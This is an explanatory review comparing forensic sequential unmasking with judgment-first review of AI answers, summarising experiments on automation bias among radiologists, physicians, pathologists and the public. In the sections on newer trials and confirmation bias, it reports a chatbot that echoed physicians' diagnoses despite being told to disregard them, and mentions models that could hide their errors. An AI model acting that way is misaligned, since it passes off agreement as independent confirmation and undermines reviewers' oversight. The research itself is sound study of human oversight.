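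If most of the twelve points had been yellow or red, the laboratory could have acted before anyone saw the suspect's print. Several examiners could have marked the window print independently and then agreed on a joint reading.

The laboratory can also use the confidence ratings to count how many certain and uncertain points its examiners change. But the rule works only if confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy, and Dror and colleagues offer no evidence on whether it is. An examiner who wants to stay free to change points later could also mark nearly everything yellow.

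### Deciding the order of everything else

In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka extended the method to fields such as pathology and digital forensics, where examiners often don't have two samples to compare. LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), as they called it, is also meant to reduce random disagreement between examiners. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. Fixing the order in which examiners receive information would remove one source of variation, but nobody knows how much of that 10% is due to order.

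LSU-E orders information by three criteria:

- biasing power, or how strongly the information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion
- objectivity, or how little its meaning depends on who interprets it
- relevance, or how essential it is to the task

Examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

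Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet for casework. For each piece of information, the user writes down its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and describes any steps taken to limit its influence. Low ratings are better, so more subjective or less relevant information gets higher ratings. The table gives some of the ratings they suggest for fingerprint work.

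| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene print | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer's ranking of possible matches | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The examiner needs the suspect's print but sees it late because it is suggestive, and should never see a confession, which is both suggestive and irrelevant. The computer's ranking of candidate prints falls between these two cases. Quigley-McBride and colleagues propose that a second analyst run the database search and shuffle the candidates before passing them to the examiner. The examiner judges the shuffled prints, then sees the ranks and similarity scores, and has to document and justify any change of mind.

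These ratings are informed judgments, and the worksheet has no formula for combining them. A laboratory could withhold everything above a certain rating, but it would have to choose the limit carefully. If it withheld everything with a biasing power above 3, examiners would never see the suspect's print and could not make a comparison. Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave the choice of limits to later research.

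People can also disagree about which information is relevant. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a letter responding to LSU-E, discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video of the death before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point that investigators should never ignore. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway, so a pathologist who knew nothing about the restraint could easily have misread the death.

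They suggest identifying irrelevant facts by imagining the same events with different people. If a large man had knelt on the neck of a small, handcuffed woman until she died, would anyone list the fentanyl in her blood as a cause of death? If changing only the people's identities changes the answer, those identities should be hidden. This test is useful for race or occupation, but less so for facts such as medical history, which can be both relevant and misleading.

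How well the worksheet protects against bias also depends on who fills it in. A case manager can use it to decide what to hide from the examiner, and this works even if the examiner knows nothing about bias. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues also recommend it for examiners, who have to read information before they can rate it. An examiner who gives a confession a 5 for biasing power already knows about the confession and can only try to resist its influence. Used that way, the worksheet is closer to awareness training than to a procedural control.

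### Case managers, blind verification and line-ups

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is one of several controls that a laboratory can combine. Case managers withhold information that examiners never need, such as a suspect's criminal record, while LSU delays information that examiners need but that could bias them if they saw it too soon. A case manager alone would not have prevented the original error in the Mayfield case, because the main source of bias was the reference print itself.

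Gebharter (2026) describes what philosophers and legal scholars call the criminalist's paradox, in which irrelevant information can make an examiner's conclusions more reliable but also makes them depend on other evidence in the case. A court that wants to weigh a fingerprint and a confession separately may reasonably prefer an independent opinion from an examiner who hasn't seen this information, even if that opinion is slightly less accurate.

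Blind verification keeps the first examiner's conclusion, and ideally the notes as well, from the second examiner. The laboratory also has to send some non-matches for verification, because a verifier who receives only declared matches can guess the first examiner's conclusion. Even then, both examiners may make the same mistake, because a non-matching pair that closely resembles a match is likely to fool both of them. If each wrongly matched 1 in 100 non-matching pairs, both would be wrong on more than the 1 pair in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent.

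An evidence line-up hides which sample belongs to the suspect. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent. A story about the suspect then has less influence on the examiner, who cannot tell which print it applies to. Line-ups also reveal some errors, since any match with a filler must be wrong. A laboratory could use a line-up within LSU by showing it after the examiner has recorded what the crime-scene print contains.

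### Is LSU just blinding?

Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2017), in *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease*, reviewed research on reducing bias in forensic science and medicine. They found that the focus had moved from raising awareness of bias to strategies for reducing it. Forensic scientists had concentrated on controlling misleading context, while medical researchers had tried checklists and hypothetical scenarios. They concluded that no single strategy had proved generally effective, and recommended studying errors within particular fields and finding better ways to communicate uncertainty.

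In a 2017 commentary, Osborne objected that they had wrongly equated LSU with blinding. LSU initially keeps examiners from seeing reference samples, but it also sets the order of the work and requires examiners to document the crime-scene evidence before the comparison. Dror draws a similar distinction between LSU and simply hiding irrelevant information. By contrast, Houck's *Sequential Unmasking* (2022) presents the method as a reworking of conventional blind testing for forensic work.

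This dispute is partly about words, but it affects what counts as evidence. When a critic asked for data on sequential unmasking, Krane and colleagues replied that scientists in most fields use blind procedures when they have to interpret data subjectively. That experience supports the blinding part of LSU. If LSU is more than blinding, as Osborne argues, its confidence ratings and limits on revision need separate tests.

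Osborne also rejected a description of three of Osborne's own studies as having "mixed results." Context had made participants more likely to declare a match between fingerprints but not between bite marks. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ, but they mean that evidence from one field may not hold in another. Neither objection addresses the main conclusion of Lockhart and Satya-Murti, because evidence that context biases examiners does not show that a particular procedure prevents that bias.

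### Evidence of a problem and evidence of a solution

The biologist Jeffrey Wells raised this difficulty soon after the 2008 proposal. He agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence how analysts interpret a sample, but pointed out that nobody knew how often it did, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was necessary but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency. That is a fair reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence that sequential unmasking works.

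They also cited studies of bias in other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum read those studies and found that they gave weaker support than the citations implied. Several tested only students, and one that tested 180 mental health experts found no significant bias. The two small experiments with fingerprint experts did show some influence, but mostly in leading experts to abandon matches they had previously declared. They seldom declared new ones. Sequential unmasking is meant above all to prevent false matches, so this evidence supports it less than it first seems to.

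The research has grown since then. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields in which potentially biasing information influenced judgments. They chose only studies that had found an effect, so the list cannot show how often researchers looked for an effect and found none.

An experiment on fingerprint examiners comes closer to testing LSU. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to accept a print when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. This supports the first step of LSU by showing that a reference print can change how professionals assess the crime-scene print. But the experiment measured only whether examiners considered a print usable, so it cannot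 show whether seeing the print alone first would reduce wrong conclusions.

None of these papers reports an experiment comparing the accuracy of examiners who followed LSU with that of examiners who followed ordinary practice.

### Tests of evidence line-ups

Researchers have run that kind of comparison for evidence line-ups. *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (Quigley-McBride and Wells, 2017) presented the method as a way to keep context from influencing judgments of the suspect's sample. In their later published study, line-ups neutralized the effect of context on novices comparing fingerprints. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020) repeated and extended that study, and its second experiment used line-ups only to verify an earlier decision. In both experiments, line-ups reduced the influence of suggestive context and the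 number of innocent suspects participants wrongly matched. Using line-ups only for verification would save a laboratory a lot of work, since someone has to find suitable fillers for each one.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) also measured the drawbacks. In its two experiments, 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students each judged eight crime-scene prints, half of which matched the suspect. Some participants compared each print with the suspect's print alone, while others compared it with a line-up of the suspect's print and three fillers.

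| | Suspect's print alone | Line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: innocent suspect matched | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Undergraduates: guilty suspect missed | 32.3% | 61.5% |
| Forensic students: innocent suspect matched | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Forensic students: guilty suspect missed | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Line-ups cut false matches with the suspect by about two thirds, but participants also missed many more true ones. Among the undergraduates, $d'$ works out to about 0.8 with either method, so line-ups did not make them better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. But matches with the suspect were more reliable. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, 74% were correct with a line-up and 65% without.

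The students with a line-up were not more careful, either. When the suspect was innocent, they declared a match with someone 73% of the time, about twice as often as undergraduates who saw only the suspect's print. Most of these wrong matches were to fillers, so they could not harm the suspect. That protection would be valuable in real casework, but when an examiner picks a filler, the laboratory still does not know whether the suspect left the crime-scene print.

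Participants who chose a filler immediately learned that they were wrong. The researchers expected this feedback to reduce overconfidence, but participants who used line-ups were more overconfident in the matches they declared. Among the undergraduates, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 28 percentage points with line-ups and by less than one point without them. Their confidence did not become noticeably more realistic over the eight trials. The researchers think line-ups may have increased overconfidence by making the task harder, since people tend to be more overconfident on difficult tasks. Eight trials is also very little practice, and the feedback did not explain what participants had misread.

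The experiments left out two important features of real work. Participants heard no misleading story about the suspect, so line-ups could not provide their main intended benefit. Participants also could not answer "inconclusive," as professional examiners can.

In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, Kukucka, Dror and colleagues (2020) tested 43 experienced examiners and allowed inconclusive answers. The examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers with line-ups than without them. They made few errors with either method, though the line-ups occasionally exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

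Experts rarely match prints wrongly, which makes it very hard to test whether a procedure reduces these errors. In the research on expertise described earlier, experts wrongly matched 0.68% of highly similar prints. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a procedure that halved that rate, researchers would need about 6,900 comparisons of non-matching prints in each group. A study of 43 examiners can easily detect the loss of correct identifications but still miss a worthwhile reduction in false ones.

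One alternative would keep the feedback without making each comparison harder. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes Guyll and Madon's proposal that a go-between give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one with a known answer, without saying which is which. Nobody had tested the proposal when the paper appeared in 2025.

### What laboratories have adopted

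Laboratories have started using LSU without waiting for trials. According to Dror, the FBI put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, partly in response to the Inspector General's findings on the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that more laboratories are using LSU, but that few have published accounts of how they do it. The accounts they cite come from work on firearms, bloodstains and insects found at crime scenes.

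Such reports of adoption can show that a procedure is practical, but not that it prevents errors. A laboratory that gets no feedback on its errors could use LSU for years and not know whether it was making fewer of them. LSU may still make the laboratory's testimony more persuasive. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures for controlling context. They consider this an appropriate use of the information, but it is appropriate only if the procedures make experts more accurate.

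### Is procedure better than awareness?

The claim that procedure works better than awareness rests on evidence that context biases experts, doubts about whether people can correct their own biases, and the argument that people cannot be influenced by something they have not seen. None of the forensic studies above tested the claim directly by assigning some examiners to LSU and others to awareness training and comparing their errors.

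That last argument is very strong for the first record. If an examiner marks a print before seeing the suspect's, the suspect's print cannot have influenced those marks, however biased the examiner may be. No course can guarantee that. But the examiner reaches a conclusion only after seeing both prints, and may still discount differences or give too much weight to similarities. LSU preserves the first reading, which makes some of this visible, and its limits on revision may prevent some of it. How much LSU improves the final conclusion is unknown. Guessing would be unwise, because feedback in the line-up experiments did not reduce overconfidence as the researchers had predicted.

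A laboratory can still reasonably adopt LSU before anyone has settled this. Unlike a line-up, it adds no fillers to confuse the examiner, and the examiner eventually sees everything relevant. Its main drawbacks are the extra time it takes and the risk of hiding or delaying something important. It also needs enforcement, because an examiner can set the first reading aside, as the FBI's examiner did in the Mayfield case. Training may help by persuading examiners to follow the procedure, even if it does little to help them resist bias on their own.

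## Does it help to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer?

In AI review, the closest counterpart of sequential unmasking is judgment-first review, in which reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI cannot have influenced that first answer. But organizations act on the answer reviewers give after seeing the AI's, and experiments have found smaller and less consistent benefits for that final answer. People who answer first tend to follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong.

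### How well the forensic procedure fits

| Sequential unmasking | Judgment-first review |
|---|---|
| The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone | The reviewer studies the scan, essay or case file alone |
| The examiner records the print's features and how certain each one is | The reviewer records an answer, sometimes with a confidence rating |
| The case manager releases the suspect's print | The software shows the AI's answer |
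| The examiner compares the prints and reaches a conclusion | The reviewer compares the answers and keeps or changes the first one |
| The laboratory limits or checks changes to the first record | The software usually allows any change |

The first row matches well, but the others less closely. The examiner's first record only lists features, while a reviewer usually commits to a conclusion straight away and so has more to defend if the AI disagrees.

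The suspect's print also differs from an AI's answer because it is raw evidence that the examiner needs to make a comparison. An AI's answer is an opinion about evidence the reviewer already has, which makes it more like another examiner's conclusion. A forensic laboratory can permanently withhold that conclusion from the examiner, but a reviewer must eventually see the AI's output to decide whether to use it. The AI's answer is often relevant, too. If an AI is right about 90% of similar scans, a doctor who disagrees with it has a good reason to look again. Strict limits on revision, which protect an examiner's first reading, would stop the doctor from acting on that reason.

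A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, but a reviewer can't come up with their own version of a long report or a thousand lines of code without doing the whole job. The reviewer could instead list beforehand what good output must contain, such as the situations a program has to handle, and check the output against that list. This gives less protection, because the AI's choices will still shape how the reviewer sees everything the list left out.

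The procedure works more naturally when the AI evaluates a document that someone else wrote. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for tasks such as peer review that hides the AI's evaluation until reviewers have completed their own. It then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a research paper but did not test whether it improved reviewers' decisions.

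### Early experiments with the public

Many real systems show the AI's answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the estimate and then confirm or change it, without stating a view of their own. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

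Agudo and colleagues imitated this process with 150 members of the Spanish public. Each participant judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to one verdict. An invented AI also rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment, while the others gave their own judgment first. In this experiment and a second one, wrong AI ratings made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the ratings before making their own judgment.

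That result follows partly from the design, since people who have not yet seen a wrong rating cannot be misled by it, and their judgments ought to be better. The finding shows that an early AI answer can distort people's judgment. To learn whether the procedure works, researchers also have to look at what people decide after seeing the AI's answer.

In an influential earlier study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that push people to think before they accept advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it to make a similar-tasting dish with less of it. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less than those who saw it immediately, though they still showed some automation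 bias.

As a group, the forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The forcing functions also helped people with a high "need for cognition," who enjoy effortful thinking, more than they helped others. Judgment-first review might therefore do less for reviewers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it most.

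Two other early experiments had weaker results. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Estimates were most accurate when people made their own before seeing an algorithm's, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, call the gain marginal. They also mention a similar experiment of their own, where the order made no detectable difference.

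### Radiologists who went first

Fogliato and colleagues then tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight made provisional decisions, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their decisions.

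Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, and those who judged the case before seeing it agreed on 89%. This gap looks small partly because most findings were plainly absent, so nearly everyone agreed about them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the output immediately reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged the case first.

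The flags themselves seem to have influenced the radiologists. The AI flagged findings at 60–65% confidence but not those at 55–59%, although the confidence levels were almost the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the unflagged findings and 48% of the flagged ones. Those who judged the case before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. Some of the increase in this second group must have another cause, because these radiologists hardly ever changed their minds after seeing the flags.

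Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once were 91% accurate overall, compared with 90% for those who judged the case first. The AI alone was 94% accurate. To understand why the radiologists' results were similar, Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, because the correct answers were most reliable for those findings.

| Accuracy on these findings | AI's output shown at once | Own judgment first |
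|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Going first cost two percentage points when the AI was right and gained four when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, the two effects balance when

$$2(1-p) = 4p,$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. On these figures, going first raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is wrong on 6% of findings, it would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. The differences are too uncertain to use as a rule, and the four-point gain could easily be chance. But the calculation, which counts every error equally, shows that judgment-first review can reduce over-reliance and still add errors, like the warning in the earlier hypothetical example.

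The order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they judged the case first. For less urgent findings, they reported 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated. If the pattern holds, judging before seeing the AI's answer would matter most for routine decisions, which organizations may be least willing to slow down.

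### Newer trials have not settled the matter

In the largest recent test with doctors, those who saw the AI's answer first did slightly better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 US physicians to use a customized version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, weigh the evidence and suggest next steps. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary medical resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

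Physicians who assessed the case first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who started with the AI's analysis scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that started with the AI did 8.9% better, a significant difference.

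However, the trial provides little evidence about how judging first works when the AI is wrong. The AI scored 87% on its own and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so there were few mistakes to prevent. Order also wasn't the only difference between the groups. Physicians who judged the case first automatically saw a summary comparing their reasoning with the AI's, while this summary was optional for the other group.

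Smaller studies and second-hand reports have mixed results. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors became more accurate whether they used the AI during their own reasoning or after it. Different groups of doctors used the two methods, so the study cannot show which is better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce AI-induced bias in 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

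The most favorable newer result comes from sleep medicine. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who look for brief arousals in sleep recordings. Their systematic undercounting was about 24 percentage points lower when they scored a recording themselves and then used the AI as a quality check than when they used it from the start. The timing had no significant overall effect on how well they identified individual arousals. The total count can improve even when identification doesn't, because a false arousal can offset a missed one. Many scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start.

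The trial by Everett and colleagues also showed that a chatbot's answer can change depending on what the reviewer has written, whereas a suspect's print stays the same whatever a forensic examiner writes. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI was sometimes influenced even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same problem. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The simplest solution is for the reviewer and the AI to each answer before seeing the other's answer.

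### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Judgment-first review creates a record that shows when the AI's answer led a reviewer to abandon a correct one. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured how often this happens in pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

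In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold switched to the wrong side by following a wrong prediction. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one by following a correct prediction. The estimates still became more accurate on average, with their mean distance from the true percentage falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points when experts had no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds.

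These results are compatible because how far an expert's estimate moves doesn't determine whether it crosses the threshold. If the true figure is 20%, an expert who moves from 24% to 26% has made a new error, while one who moves from 80% to 40% is still wrong, though much closer to the truth.

The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of experts swayed by the AI must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second look even without the AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task alone to show how many.

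Wrong AI predictions led people to abandon right answers equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 cases each. But the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. These results don't show whether judging a case first protects people, because everyone made their first estimates alone and may not have remembered them two weeks later. Testing the procedure would require another group that saw the AI's prediction from the start.

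### An AI that offers evidence but no answer

Another way to keep an AI's answer from influencing reviewers is to have the AI help them examine the evidence for different possibilities without recommending one. Benk and Miller tested this design in their experiment on finding themes in sets of words. People who explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working without AI in their threshold for declaring a theme present. When people could explore alternatives but also saw a recommendation, the downward shift described earlier remained.

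The advantage of offering only evidence is less certain than this sounds. The threshold was 0.09 lower with evidence alone than with no AI, and 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, but the difference between these two reductions could be due to chance. A lower threshold could also have helped, because people without AI were very reluctant to declare a theme (their average $c$ was 1.16).

Accuracy was about the same in all groups, but the evidence-only group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a plain recommendation. A medical study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), also found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between an AI that only summarized information and one that added recommendations. Withholding the AI's answer may preserve people's usual standard of evidence, but neither study shows that it leads to better decisions.

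### When reviewers know too little to judge

Judgment-first review assumes that the reviewer has some useful knowledge to record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had very little. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded a guess and how confident they were in it. They then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. The model had correctly answered three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

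Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

According to the published figures, the model was wrong on one question for each participant, or 192 in all, and participants ended up right on 72 of these. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. They therefore corrected 72 of the model's errors but introduced about 103 new ones.

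Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people detected errors. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to accept it. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on more capable models whose mistakes are consistent, or on models that hide their errors.

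Everyone in this study guessed before seeing the model's answer, so the study shows the limits of guessing first but not how it compares with seeing the answer first. That comparison would need a second group that saw the model's answer before giving any opinion. Many other studies also lack such a group because they collect a first answer only to measure reliance, a design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as widely adopted. If giving a first answer also reduces reliance, these studies may underestimate how much people rely on AI at work, where they often see its answer immediately.

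### Arguments for both answers

After guessing, and before questioning the model, half the participants in the first study also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias by making people consider the alternative. This method could also help reviewers who cannot form a useful opinion of their own, since it does not depend on how good their first guess is.

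People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for those who did not, but they did not improve significantly more on their first guesses. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Those made up only a quarter of the questions, so a ten-point improvement on them would have raised overall accuracy by 2.5 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is promising but unconfirmed.

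Reading both arguments also made people's confidence less realistic overall. Their average Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted the model more, which usually helped because the model was usually right. Two-sided arguments might do better where the model is wrong more often, or where confident mistakes are especially harmful.

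Recchia and colleagues compare their result with a study by Kenton and colleagues in which language models were the judges. Seeing arguments for both sides helped those judges when the AI they were checking was wrong, but hurt them when it was right. The human participants in Recchia's study did not do worse when the AI was right. Neither study shows how professional reviewers would respond, and an expert may already know the best argument against a wrong answer.

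### Research after the AI has answered

Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources in their second study. They paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded a first opinion and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

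Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, treats this as the main experiment and the first one as preliminary. It quotes participants who took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One found the legal material hard to follow and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." On the questions the AI got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

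Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. This is plausible, but GPT-4's wrong answers may also have looked convincing to anyone searching the web. Separating the two causes would require some participants to research the same questions without knowing the AI's answer. Ten people did so, outside the randomized comparison. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two of them did better than everyone in that group.

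Recording a first opinion did not stop the AI's answer from shaping the research that followed. Participants gave that opinion before doing any research, so they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's detailed argument. To follow the forensic procedure more closely, reviewers would do their research first, record what they found and only then look at the AI's answer. This would take much longer than making a quick guess.

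### What going first costs

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may add less time than expected. Radiologists in both of Fogliato and colleagues' groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray. But some took one minute and others more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. In both studies, the comparison group also had to work through each case. In an office where staff mostly click to confirm the AI's answer, judging first could use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

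A more serious drawback is that reviewers can become attached to their first answer. The radiologists who went first revised only 5% of the decisions on which they had disagreed with the AI. They should probably have revised many more. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings and were right 90% of the time, while the AI was right 94% of the time. Since each decision was a yes or a no, these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons for keeping a first answer, including the effort of reopening a finished case and the discomfort of contradicting oneself.

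The physicians were more willing than the radiologists to change their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. This is possibly because they saw a comparison of the two sets of diagnoses with comments on each, while the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. The tasks differed in other ways, but asking reviewers to resolve a specific disagreement seems more useful than asking whether they want to change their answer.

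Reviewers can also start giving their first answers without much thought. In the X-ray study, every finding was already set to "no," so a hurried radiologist could have revealed the AI's output without examining anything. Nothing suggests that this happened, but radiologists in a busy hospital would be more tempted to do it than those in an experiment. Even in the physicians' trial, where a researcher was present throughout, 6 of the 43 physicians assigned to answer before the AI did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers.

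Judgment-first review records each reviewer's answer before they see the AI's, so an organization can check whether the step is working. If reviewers enter their first answers within seconds, or if those answers are no better than guesses, the step is adding delay without adding an independent opinion. The organization can also count how often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, provided that someone later finds out the right answers.

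## Which other review procedures make AI errors easier to catch?

Judgment-first review takes time and suits some work badly, such as checking a long report. Other procedures keep the AI's answer visible but change the score or label shown with it, the work needed to correct it, how often it is wrong, or who else checks it, among other things. Researchers have tested a few of these on people reviewing AI output, but others are only recommendations, many from forensic science. Several of the tested procedures changed how readily people rejected output without making them better at telling correct output from incorrect.

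### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

Facial recognition systems, like the fingerprint searches described earlier, give an examiner a list of possible matches, often with a score for each. If the scores are hidden and the list is in random order, the examiner has to decide by comparing the faces.

The best evidence that the order of results matters comes from fingerprint searches. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled a computer's search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They presumably thought the computer had ranked the results, so the experiment shows that a ranking can mislead professionals. It doesn't show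 how they would do with a list they knew was shuffled, though they would then have little reason to favor the top.

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether a program's scores influence how people compare faces, using 149 participants recruited online. Participants compared a picture of a robber with three other faces, which had supposedly received scores of 98, 90 and 84 from a facial recognition program. The scores had nothing to do with the faces. Participants rated the faces with higher scores as more similar to the robber, with averages of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7. But their choice of culprit did not follow the scores. About a quarter chose nobody, and the rest divided almost evenly between the three faces (34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6%).

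Only 110 people chose a face, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on that choice. The 95% confidence interval for the share who chose the top-scoring face runs from about 26% to 43%. That face also always came first, so its position may explain some of the effect on the ratings. If a police force hid the scores but kept the order, part of the problem might remain.

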